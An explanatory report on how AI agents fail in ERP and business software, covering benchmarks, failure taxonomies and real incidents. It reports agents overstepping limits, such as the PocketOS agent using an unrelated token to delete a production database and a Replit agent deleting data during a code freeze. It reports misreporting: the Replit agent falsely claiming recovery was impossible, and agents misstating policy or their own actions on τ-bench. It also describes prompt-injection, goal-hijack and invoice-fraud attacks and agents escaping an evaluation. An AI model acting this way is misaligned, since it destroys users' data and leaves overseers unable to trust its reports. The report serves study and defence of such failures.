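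### Tests on SAP, Workday and other products

No public test seems to measure how often agents fail in a live SAP, Oracle or Workday system. The closest is *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), which tested five agents that operate a screen on mock versions of SAP, Workday, Salesforce and the expenses program Concur. The agents succeeded in 67% to 85% of simple actions, such as picking a date, but in only 9% to 19% of complex tasks. People who had never used the applications succeeded in 97.9% of the simple actions and 61.2% of the complex tasks.

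Only 40 of the 90 complex tasks imitate business applications, though, and eight of those involve looking up and analysing stock in SAP. The other 50 include jobs such as copying data between forms. UiPath, whose employees wrote the paper, sells automation software and tested its own agent alongside the others. The models also date from 2025, so the low scores are better evidence of how difficult long screen tasks are than of how present-day agents perform in SAP.

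Other tests use ERP software but measure something else. *EntWorld* (2026) generates on-screen tasks for ERP, customer and IT service systems from their databases, and Rana and Ivanov describe most of these tasks as looking up information. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) includes questions about invoices and three-way matches in Microsoft Dynamics 365 Finance, such as how many invoices await approval. Answering them changes no records. Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* tests whether agents can repair the code of Dynamics 365 Business Central. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 67.9%, but that score doesn't show whether an agent can order panels that will arrive on time.

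## What has gone wrong in real deployments?

The failures in ERP-Bench damaged only test databases, but on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The incident is unusually well documented because both the founder and the hosting company published accounts, though they disagree on several points.

### The deletion at PocketOS

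The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder, described the run the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026):

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.
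3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway's API a single request, volumeDelete, with the ID of a volume.
5. The API deleted the volume, which held the production database (the live one that customers were using). The backups disappeared with it.

Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The next morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

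Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token was valid, so the API carried out the request as it would for any other program. Railway could see that request but presumably not the agent's work before it, so Crane is the only source for the staging task and the credential mismatch.

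The two accounts differ on three points:

| Point | Crane, the day after | Railway's later post |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token has full rights, and Railway offers no way to limit them. | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make it obvious which one to pick. |
| Backups | They were in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them. | The deletion made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps separate copies off site. |
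| Recovery | The newest recoverable backup was three months old, and Railway could not say whether it could recover more. | Railway recovered the database, and the customer has all its data. |

The disagreement about tokens is partly about what "limit" means. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a program can act, such as one project or environment. Crane also wanted to restrict what a program can do, so that a token for web domains could not delete anything. A token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from the production volume, but the agent might still have deleted a test database.

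Railway's account of the recovery is probably right. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane himself announced that Railway had recovered the data, and it describes the recovery as "apparently" complete. But only Railway has stated that PocketOS got everything back, and it has an interest in saying so.

Many summaries still repeat the account given that weekend. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says the data was restored from the three-month-old backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, records "significant data loss". The date also varies: a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April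 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

Reporters also added inferences. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of strictly in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. Both accounts can be true in a sense, because the agent started in staging and the token gave it access to production, though Crane did not knowingly grant that access.

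### Railway's 48-hour delay

Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deleting the backups.

Railway already knew that deleting a volume through the API worked differently from deleting it in the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

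The delay helps customers who notice a deletion within two days. Crane noticed almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A wrong purchase order can go unnoticed for much longer.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It said it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and that it had broken a rule against destructive actions the user had not requested. Crane presented this as a confession "on the record". Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, also accepted the explanation as true, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*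 warned that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

A model writes an explanation like this as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. This conversation already contained the rules, the deletion and a question from a user whose data was gone. An apology listing every broken rule was a likely continuation, whether or not it described what led to the deletion. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* links the apology's tone to the general obsequiousness of chatbots.

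Models can also confess to things they did not do, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the PayPal checkout from CRM-Agent-Bench.

Some of the confession could be checked against the full trace, which would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation before it sent the request. The trace might not show whether the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, unless it had written that down before the call. Crane's article includes the command and the confession, but not the full trace. He says that the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules.

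How to prevent a repeat depends on why the agent deleted the volume. A clear label might have stopped the agent if it mistook the production volume for a staging one, but might have made no difference if it never considered which environment the volume belonged to. A better test would be to recreate the situation many times, with and without the label, and count the deletions.

### Replit and other incidents

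In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out a Replit coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, even though Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. It also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

The agent then gave Lemkin wrong information about the damage. In posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025), he wrote that it had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

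In a post quoted by NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He called this "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. Fortune also reports improvements to the rollback system and a new mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change live code. Replit and PocketOS had much the same weakness, in that an agent working on software under development could reach live data.

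*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, describes other cases, including one from a press report about Amazon's cloud business. According to the report, a coding agent troubleshooting a production environment decided to "delete and recreate" part of it, which caused an outage of about 13 hours in systems that customers use to analyse their costs.

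Their closest example to a payment error is a cryptocurrency transfer. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one trading position. According to the user's report, the agent wrote and ran code that also moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency tied to the dollar), nearly the whole available balance, from one of the user's wallets to another. The money stayed with the user, but an agent that moves a firm's cash between accounts without permission could leave too little in one of them to pay a supplier.

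Repetition can be expensive too. Halamish and Tokarev describe a loop, meant to add information to a dataset, that made 2.3 million API calls over one weekend and ran up a bill of $47,000.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) describes a larger incident in July 2026, which happened during a test rather than in a firm's everyday use of agents. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

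### What Cyera's 188 cases include

Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. They cleaned and sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses in which agents caused damage, and 188 of these involved no outside attacker.

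The 188 is an unreliable count of agents misusing tools. The study's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218. That matches neither total, and the study does not explain the difference. Its examples include robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a Sears chatbot whose customer records were open to the public. The study connects the Sears case to badly configured storage or access controls, which is a different problem from an agent making a wrong call.

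Some incidents may also appear more than once. Halamish and Tokarev report three separate cases of looping agents, each with a bill of $47,000. Three firms could have lost the same amount, but it seems at least as likely that these are three versions of one story. The study also describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Crane had announced its recovery a month earlier.

Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Agent Guardian, a product for the problem the study describes. This is a reason to be careful with the study's total, which depends on what the researchers chose to count. Many of the incidents have public sources that anyone can check.

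The largest category was real-world damage, with 137 incidents. Of these, 65 involved deleted data or code, overwhelmingly by coding agents. Another 30 were disruptions to services or physical systems, and 19 were financial losses. The remaining 23 were silent failures, such as invented records that passed as real. Silent failures are probably the most under-represented, because someone has to discover them before anyone can report them.

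The study also found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but growing press interest would also increase the number of public reports. Without the number of agents in use, these figures can't show whether each agent became more or less likely to cause damage.

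Surveys can capture incidents that firms never publish. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, 65% of organisations reported at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous year. Unintended actions in business processes were a consequence in 41% of cases, which apparently means 41% of the affected organisations. These figures are second-hand, from a Claw Times report based on an Infosecurity Magazine article. An "unintended action" could be anything from a misdirected email to a false payment.

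### Few public cases from ERP, HR and finance software

None of Halamish and Tokarev's examples took place in ERP or HR software, and detailed public accounts of agents damaging records in such systems seem to be rare. PocketOS did lose business records, including bookings and customer profiles, but the agent bypassed the application and deleted the disk that stored them, so no rule in the application could have stopped it. ERPNext's protection of ledger entries would similarly not stop a call that deletes the storage they are in.

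The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that agents are safe in ERP systems. A missing database stops a company from working, and its customers notice the same day. But if an agent at Fabrikam orders fifty machines instead of five, the company may not notice until they are delivered. Fabrikam could then return the machines and correct the records without telling anyone except Contoso. Users of coding agents, by contrast, often report problems in public forums, and several of Cyera's examples come from these.

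The shortage doesn't prove that there are many hidden failures either. Firms may let agents do little in these systems without a person checking.

### How much freedom deployed agents have

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for that explanation in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or in a pilot. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common areas of use.

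Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Most of these agents would therefore stop for a person long before the end of a typical ERP-Bench task.

The interviews show a similar pattern, with developers fixing the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of the 20 cases. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and only in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

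Teams also limited what agents could change. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot alter the systems. In other deployments, software checks an agent's changes before they reach production, or the agent has only the permissions of the employee using it. About half of the surveyed agents serve a company's own staff, who can often catch a mistake before it affects a customer.

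Even with these limits, some errors are slow to appear. Pan and colleagues note that developers of insurance agents may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. A step limit also does little to prevent a single destructive call, like the one at PocketOS.

Pan and colleagues found many of the teams in the study through their professional networks, so the sample is not random, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They finished collecting data in November 2025, just before the rise in public incidents that Halamish and Tokarev describe, and firms may have given their agents more freedom since then.

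## How are these failures classified?

A report on the PocketOS deletion could record a wrong guess by the agent, a token with too many permissions, or the loss of a customer database. All three are accurate, but they classify the failure in different ways. Researchers and security organisations have published several classification schemes since 2025. Some sort failures by what the agent did or which part of the system was at fault, and others by the damage or by whether an attacker was involved. Two firms with identical incidents could therefore report very different shares of "tool misuse" if they used different schemes.

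### What the agent did

*Agent-Diff* has the most detailed labels for mistakes in business software. Nine models worked on 224 tasks in copies of four services: Slack (chat), Box (files), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar. For each model and task, the researchers used one run with the service's API documentation and one without, 4,032 in total. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine models, then checked each run for 31 kinds of error and had to quote the trace as evidence.

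One of the 31 labels, dependency_ordering_error, is for actions in the wrong sequence. It excludes missing steps, so the four kinds of unintended sequencing end up under different labels:

| What happened to the step | Closest label | Category in the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered | dependency_ordering_error | Reasoning failures |
| Skipped | incomplete_execution_error (planned a step but never tried it) or premature_termination_error (stopped, believing the task was done) | Incomplete execution |
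| Repeated | state_tracking_error (forgot an earlier action) or infinite_loop_error | Reasoning failures |
| Added | No exact match; perhaps goal_misalignment_error (solved a different problem) | Reasoning failures |

The published frequencies are for six merged categories:

| Category | Share of runs with at least one such error (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning failures | 53.6 |
| Parameter errors | 43.3 |
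| Hallucination (inventing results, actions or facts) | 36.8 |
| Incomplete execution | 29.5 |
| Execution errors (malformed data or code that crashes) | 19.6 |
| Endpoint selection (calling the wrong API function) | 10.3 |

The ordering label is one of 16 that make up "reasoning failures", so the 53.6% is an upper limit on how often agents got the order wrong. The real figure could be far lower.

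The percentages include runs that succeeded, so a common error isn't necessarily a serious one. When agents had the relevant documentation, 54.8% of the runs with an execution error still passed, but none of those with incomplete execution did.

The labels also don't identify causes. Documentation reduced reasoning failures by 25.9 percentage points and hallucination by 21.2 in the same models. Many of the agents that seemed to reason badly probably lacked information.

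Some labels are hard to tell apart. *Agent-Diff* illustrates "reasoning failures" with a run in which GPT-OSS-120B planned to delete an old calendar, made the other changes, never deleted it and reported that everything was done. That matches the definition of incomplete execution. A run can have several labels, so the example isn't necessarily wrong, but a firm counting skipped steps would have to check both categories.

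Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classify the behaviour of teams of agents. Their scheme is called MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. According to the conference version of the paper, they developed it from 150 traces and then used it to label more than 1,600, from seven software frameworks for building such teams. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

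- **System design**, such as disobeying the task specification or repeating a step.
- **Inter-agent misalignment**, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input.
- **Task verification**, such as stopping too early or wrongly approving faulty work.

The second group fits cases like the HR agent in EntCollabBench that finished its own updates but never contacted the colleague responsible for emails. MAST has no failure mode for taking the right steps in the wrong order.

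*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several MAST modes also need at least two agents that communicate. A single agent can't ignore a colleague's input, so it will look better than a team on that measure even if it makes just as many mistakes. MAST fits even less well when the agents belong to different firms, such as a buying agent at Fabrikam and a sales agent at Contoso. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST comes from teams with a shared workspace. Agents with separate owners and private data can't have some of the failures it lists, such as losing a shared conversation history, and they have others that it doesn't cover.

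A run can receive a MAST failure label and still reach the right answer, so a firm that counted only the labels would overstate how many runs failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to investigations by three models. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved an error in 66% of its failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 94% of its failed runs and 50% of its successful ones.

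### Which part of the system was at fault

Another approach is to classify failures by the faulty component. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 public software projects for AI agents. They recorded the type, symptom and root cause of each fault in a random sample of 385, and found 34 fault types in four parts of the architecture, including the loop in which the model reasons, the layer that connects it to tools, and the runtime environment.

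The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and "dependency drift" (21.9%), meaning changes in other software the agent relies on. Dependency drift is unrelated to the dependency ordering errors in *Agent-Diff*.

Shah and colleagues also looked for symptoms that point to a particular cause. They measured the confidence of each such rule, which for a symptom X and a cause Y is:

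confidence(X → Y) = (number of faults with both X and Y) / (number of faults with X)

If 18 of 20 faults with the same symptom also had the same cause, the rule linking them would have 90% confidence. Failed authentication requests, for example, were strongly linked to code that handles expiring credentials badly. A developer who sees this symptom could check that code first, although the rule doesn't prove that it is the cause.

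The sample provides little evidence about agents that misuse working tools. It includes only faults that developers could report and fix in code, and 234 of the 385 came from frameworks for building agents, compared with 37 from finished applications. If an agent orders fifty machines instead of five, there may be no bug to fix. Of the 145 developers who reviewed the taxonomy, 83.8% said it covered the faults they had encountered, but some suggested adding semantic failures, which would presumably include such an order.

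Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, cover mistakes by the agent as well as faults in the software around it. They give each failure four codes:

- **Source:** the agent ("agentic"), something outside it ("non-agentic"), or both ("mixed").
- **Type:** one of 65 mechanisms, such as "tool misuse" or "planning failure".
- **Stage:** the model's training (S0), understanding the goal (S1), planning (S2), execution (S3) or the final answer (S4).
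- **Capability:** what the agent was using at the time, such as reasoning or actuation (taking an action).

A failed tool call is classified by its cause. If the agent invented a parameter, the failure is agentic tool misuse. If the call was valid but the service was down, it is a non-agentic API failure. If the service returned malformed data and the agent didn't check it, the failure may be mixed. In all three cases the user sees only that the call failed, but the developer has to fix a different problem in each.

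The stage code records the stage where the mistake began, if the evidence shows this. If an agent chooses a bad tool in its plan, the mistake is coded S2, even if the agent doesn't call the tool until S3. The code doesn't record whether two actions happened in the wrong order, because both can happen within the execution stage, as when an agent pays before the goods receipt.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen classified 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report bugs:

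| Failure type | Research papers (%) | GitHub (%) |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool failure | 2.8 | 26.3 |
| Tool misuse | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| Unsafe code execution | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Planning failure | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Plan not matched by execution | 4.3 | 1.0 |

They warn that these differences may only reflect what each group notices and reports. A developer whose tool call fails can post the error message, but bad planning may be visible only to a researcher who reads the whole trace. So neither 2.8% nor 14.9% is a reliable estimate of how often agents in firms misuse tools.

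Classifying failures by both stage and capability is also less informative than it looks. Of the 30 possible combinations, one (taking an action during execution) accounts for 52.1% of the fully coded failures. Most failures involving tools in an ERP system would probably fall into this combination too.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen found that 63% of the GitHub failures they studied belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, a scheme for classifying failures in teams of agents. When they checked 50 failures individually, the share was 78%, and the two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but it makes sense that MAST leaves out many failures by single agents and external services.

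### Damage and attackers

Halamish and Tokarev sorted most of the public incidents they studied by damage, such as deleted data or financial loss. Microsoft published a taxonomy in April 2025, after testing its own agents and interviewing developers inside and outside the company, that also sorts failures partly by damage. A failure is classed as "security" if the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and as "safety" if it harms users or society. The taxonomy also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias and hallucination, that matter more once a model can act.

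The company revised the taxonomy in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven new modes:

| New mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plug-in, template or tool description from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour. |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal. |
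| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another agent believes it. |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent. |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session biases later steps. |
| MCP or plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the standard connections between models and tools, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). |
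| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals internal details, such as its tools or what triggers a human approval. |

Most of these modes involve an attacker. The revision draws on a year of red teaming, in which Microsoft's staff attacked agents to find their weaknesses. They exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. In some cases they used a chain of steps in which no single step clearly needed review, although the combined result did.

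An agent could build a similar chain by accident. For example, an agent correcting a purchase order at Fabrikam might make four small increases that are each below the approval limit but together well above it. Microsoft's finding is useful to firms that worry more about mistakes than attacks. But the findings don't measure how often such chains occur in normal use, because Microsoft describes frequencies only in words such as "very high" and red teamers look for weaknesses on purpose.

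The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is a shorter list of security risks. OWASP (2025), an open-source security organisation, released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Three of its entries are relevant here:

- **ASI01, agent goal hijack:** injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans.
- **ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation:** the agent misuses a legitimate tool.
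- **ASI03, identity and privilege abuse:** the agent reuses, escalates or leaks credentials or access that it inherited.

OWASP's tool-misuse entry covers errors as well as attacks. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists the causes as unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds excessive privileges. Of these, only manipulated tool outputs clearly require an attacker. "Unsafe chaining" is the cause closest to a sequencing error, but it could equally mean combining tools that are harmful together in any order.

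### Planted instructions in business documents

An agent reads both a supplier's invoice and the firm's instructions as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text has authority. Microsoft calls an attack through planted text cross-domain prompt injection, and its red team found such attacks the most reliable way to gain initial access to a system.

If Fabrikam lets its agent pay invoices, an attacker can make a payment through it without a password, because the ERP system accepts payments from an authorised program. Security specialists call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy", meaning that it uses its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them.

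Such an attack carries different risks from an ordinary mistake, because a low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose an agent misreads the bank details on one invoice in 1,000. Fabrikam can measure that rate on a sample and plan for it. But if a planted sentence works once in 1,000 attempts, a fraudster who can send 1,000 invoices has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and can then reuse the wording that worked.

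The response is different too. After a misread invoice, Fabrikam would correct the payment and perhaps change how the agent reads bank details. After an attack, it would also need to keep the document as evidence, look for similar ones and warn other firms.

It isn't always possible to tell whether a failure was caused by an attack. An honest clerk at Contoso might write "please pay on receipt of this invoice", and the agent might pay before the machines arrive. The trace would show the same pattern as an attack, with the agent reading a sentence and then paying. The difference is the writer's intent, which the trace doesn't record.

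### How well annotators agree

A classification is useful for counting only if different people would give the same case the same label. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

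| Labels | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Three experts | 0.88 |
| MAST | A language model and the experts | 0.77 |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen's failure types, GitHub | Two people, 150 failures | 0.65 |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen's failure types, research papers | Two people, 80 failures | 0.72 |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen's source codes, GitHub | Two people, 150 failures | 0.71 |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen's source codes, research papers | Two people, 80 failures | 0.79 |

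The two MAST figures come from Buteau's summary in *Multi Agent Systems Fail Like Organizations*. The experts revised the taxonomy until they agreed, so a firm that gave the definitions to its own staff would probably see agreement lower than 0.88.

The language model's labels were 94% accurate, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so if accuracy here means agreement with the experts, the two figures imply that chance alone would give about 74% agreement. This could be because most of the 14 modes are absent from any given run, so an annotator who often answers "absent" will often be right.

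In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators classified failures using four categories derived from MAST. When each had to choose one main category, their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure for more than two annotators that corrects for chance. They were more consistent about where to start a repair, with at least two of the three choosing the same step in 95.90% of cases. That figure isn't corrected for chance, but people are unlikely to pick the same step in a long trace by luck. An incident form should therefore include a field for the first wrong step as well as the type of failure.

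There are no comparable figures for the other schemes. Shah and colleagues measured agreement on which software projects to include and how to sort them, but two of the researchers worked out the fault labels together. *Agent-Diff* does not appear to compare its labels with human ones. Its judge was also given each run's score, and some of the runs it judged were its own. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can disagree about why a run failed even when given the same definitions. Those models were given only the final response and the correct answer, so a judge with the whole trace may do better. Even so, the percentages from *Agent-Diff* are best read as rough estimates.

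### Three cases in six schemes

The table shows how each scheme's definitions apply to the PocketOS deletion, the ERP-Bench run in which GLM-5.1 scheduled production too early, and a payment caused by planted text. Other analysts might classify some of these failures differently.

| Scheme | PocketOS deletion | Production scheduled too early | Payment caused by planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Diff* | Assumption error, if the agent guessed | Dependency ordering error, plus state hallucination for the false receipts | Perhaps goal misalignment; no label for an attack |
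| MAST | Disobeying the task specification, or failing to ask for clarification | Disobeying the task specification; no mode for wrong order | Task derailment; no mode for an attack |
| Shah and colleagues | The tool layer, if Railway's API counts as faulty | No clear place unless a bug caused the bad plan | No clear place unless a bug let the text through |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen | Agentic tool misuse, or a mixed failure | Agentic planning failure, plus tool misuse for the false receipts | Mixed, or agentic if the agent should have checked |
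| Microsoft | Security (lost availability) and safety (harm to customers) | Perhaps safety, as hallucination, for the false receipts | Cross-domain prompt injection and goal hijacking |
| OWASP | ASI02, tool misuse, and ASI03, privilege abuse | ASI02, if "unsafe chaining" covers it | ASI01, goal hijack, and ASI02, tool misuse |

The PocketOS deletion fits two OWASP entries because the agent used a legitimate tool destructively and reused a token it had found. Both entries are useful for preventing a repeat, but a firm that totals its incidents by entry will count this one twice.

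Li, Bahsoon and Chen's scheme has the opposite problem because each failure type belongs to only one source, and tool misuse is an agentic type. An analyst who thinks the broad token contributed to the deletion has to code the deletion as mixed and can't also code it as tool misuse. Only ten of their 1,196 GitHub failures are coded as mixed. Failures with more than one source may be rare, or annotators may have preferred a more specific label.

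The *Agent-Diff* label for the PocketOS failure is correct only if the agent guessed that the volume belonged to staging, and the main evidence that it did is the agent's own confession.

Only *Agent-Diff* has a label specifically for actions in the wrong order, and it can be hard to apply. When GLM-5.1 recorded parts as received before they could have arrived, it clearly acted too early. The production order is a less clear case, because the agent may have created it at a reasonable point in the run but given it too early a date. *Agent-Diff* has another label, time_orientation_error, for incorrect date calculations. It groups both labels under "reasoning failures", so the published results wouldn't show which one the judge had chosen.

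A firm that wants to count how often agents act in the wrong order could instead record which rule was broken. If an agent pays before delivery, the broken rule would be prec(receive, pay), which requires receipt before payment. A program can check this without judging how the agent reasoned. To explain the mistake, a developer would still need one of the other schemes.

### Choosing a scheme

Which classification is more useful for debugging depends on whether the software worked. If the ERP system rejected a call because of its data format, Shah and colleagues' links between symptoms and causes are a good place to start. If every call succeeded but the agent bought the wrong thing, *Agent-Diff* is more useful because its labels distinguish guesses from forgotten steps and invented facts.

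Li, Bahsoon and Chen's scheme is probably the best basis for incident reports. It separates responsibility from mechanism and has general codes for cases where there is too little evidence for a specific one. The general codes would have helped with PocketOS, where Railway's later account contradicted parts of Crane's. A firm would need to add fields for the damage and whether there was an attacker, with "unknown" as an option. It should also allow more than one contributing cause, so a report can record both the agent's decision and the token's broad permissions.

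For a security review, OWASP's ten entries are a manageable starting point, and Microsoft's failure modes provide more detail. Microsoft recommends asking whether each mode could occur in the firm's system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. Fabrikam, for example, would check who can write to the documents its agent reads and what the agent can pay without approval. This review could easily miss an agent that records false goods receipts by itself, so Fabrikam would also have to test the agent on ordinary purchases.

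## Can a run with the right end state still be a failure?

Before testing an agent on ordinary purchases, Fabrikam would have to decide whether to grade only the final records or also the agent's actions. An agent that pays Contoso early could pass if Fabrikam grades only the records, but fail if it also grades the actions.

Much of the evidence comes from the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this a "rigorous, deterministic evaluation criterion". A program can make the comparison exactly, and the agent can take any route to the right records.

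The paper also claims that the comparison shows whether the agent took the correct sequence of actions. That is true only when the order changes the final records, as it did for the τ²-bench customer whose return blocked an exchange. A skipped approval or a false statement to a customer may not show up in the database. Scoring the procedure can catch both, but it requires a list of rules and a way to judge whether a conversation followed them. The judge is often another language model, which also makes mistakes.

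### Corrupt success on τ-bench

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often successful runs contain a violation, an outcome they call corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then read every transcript, along with the policy and the correct answer, and applied four integrity checks. The examples in the table all come from runs that τ-bench scored as successful.

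| Check | What has to be true | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the policy. | The system rejected the travel certificate a customer had chosen for a refund, so Kimi-K2-Thinking used a gift card without asking. |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent describes the policy correctly. | Mistral-Large-3 told a Gold member that each passenger got one free bag. The policy allowed three or four. |
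| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions match its tool calls. | A customer confirmed a transfer to a human, but Mistral-Large-3 never made the call. |
| Data faithfulness | The agent reports tool results correctly. | Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a departure time of 5 pm for a flight that left at 11 pm. |

The judge also checked whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. A success counted as clean only if it passed all six checks. The last two columns show pass^4, the share of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts.

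| Model and domain | Success (%) | Clean success (%) | Corrupt share of successes (%) | pass^4 (%) | Clean pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 56 | 31 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68 | 16 | 76 | 46 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 | 18 | 2 |

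The checks also changed the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail on ordinary success but fell behind it on clean success.

Some of these violations would matter a great deal to a firm. In one airline run, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. Mistral-Large-3 made up a price difference of $69, the customer agreed to pay it, and the agent then charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The final database was correct because the task required the upgrade and $209 was its real price, but the customer had never agreed to that amount. An agent at Fabrikam could likewise get a manager's approval for an order at one price and place it at another.

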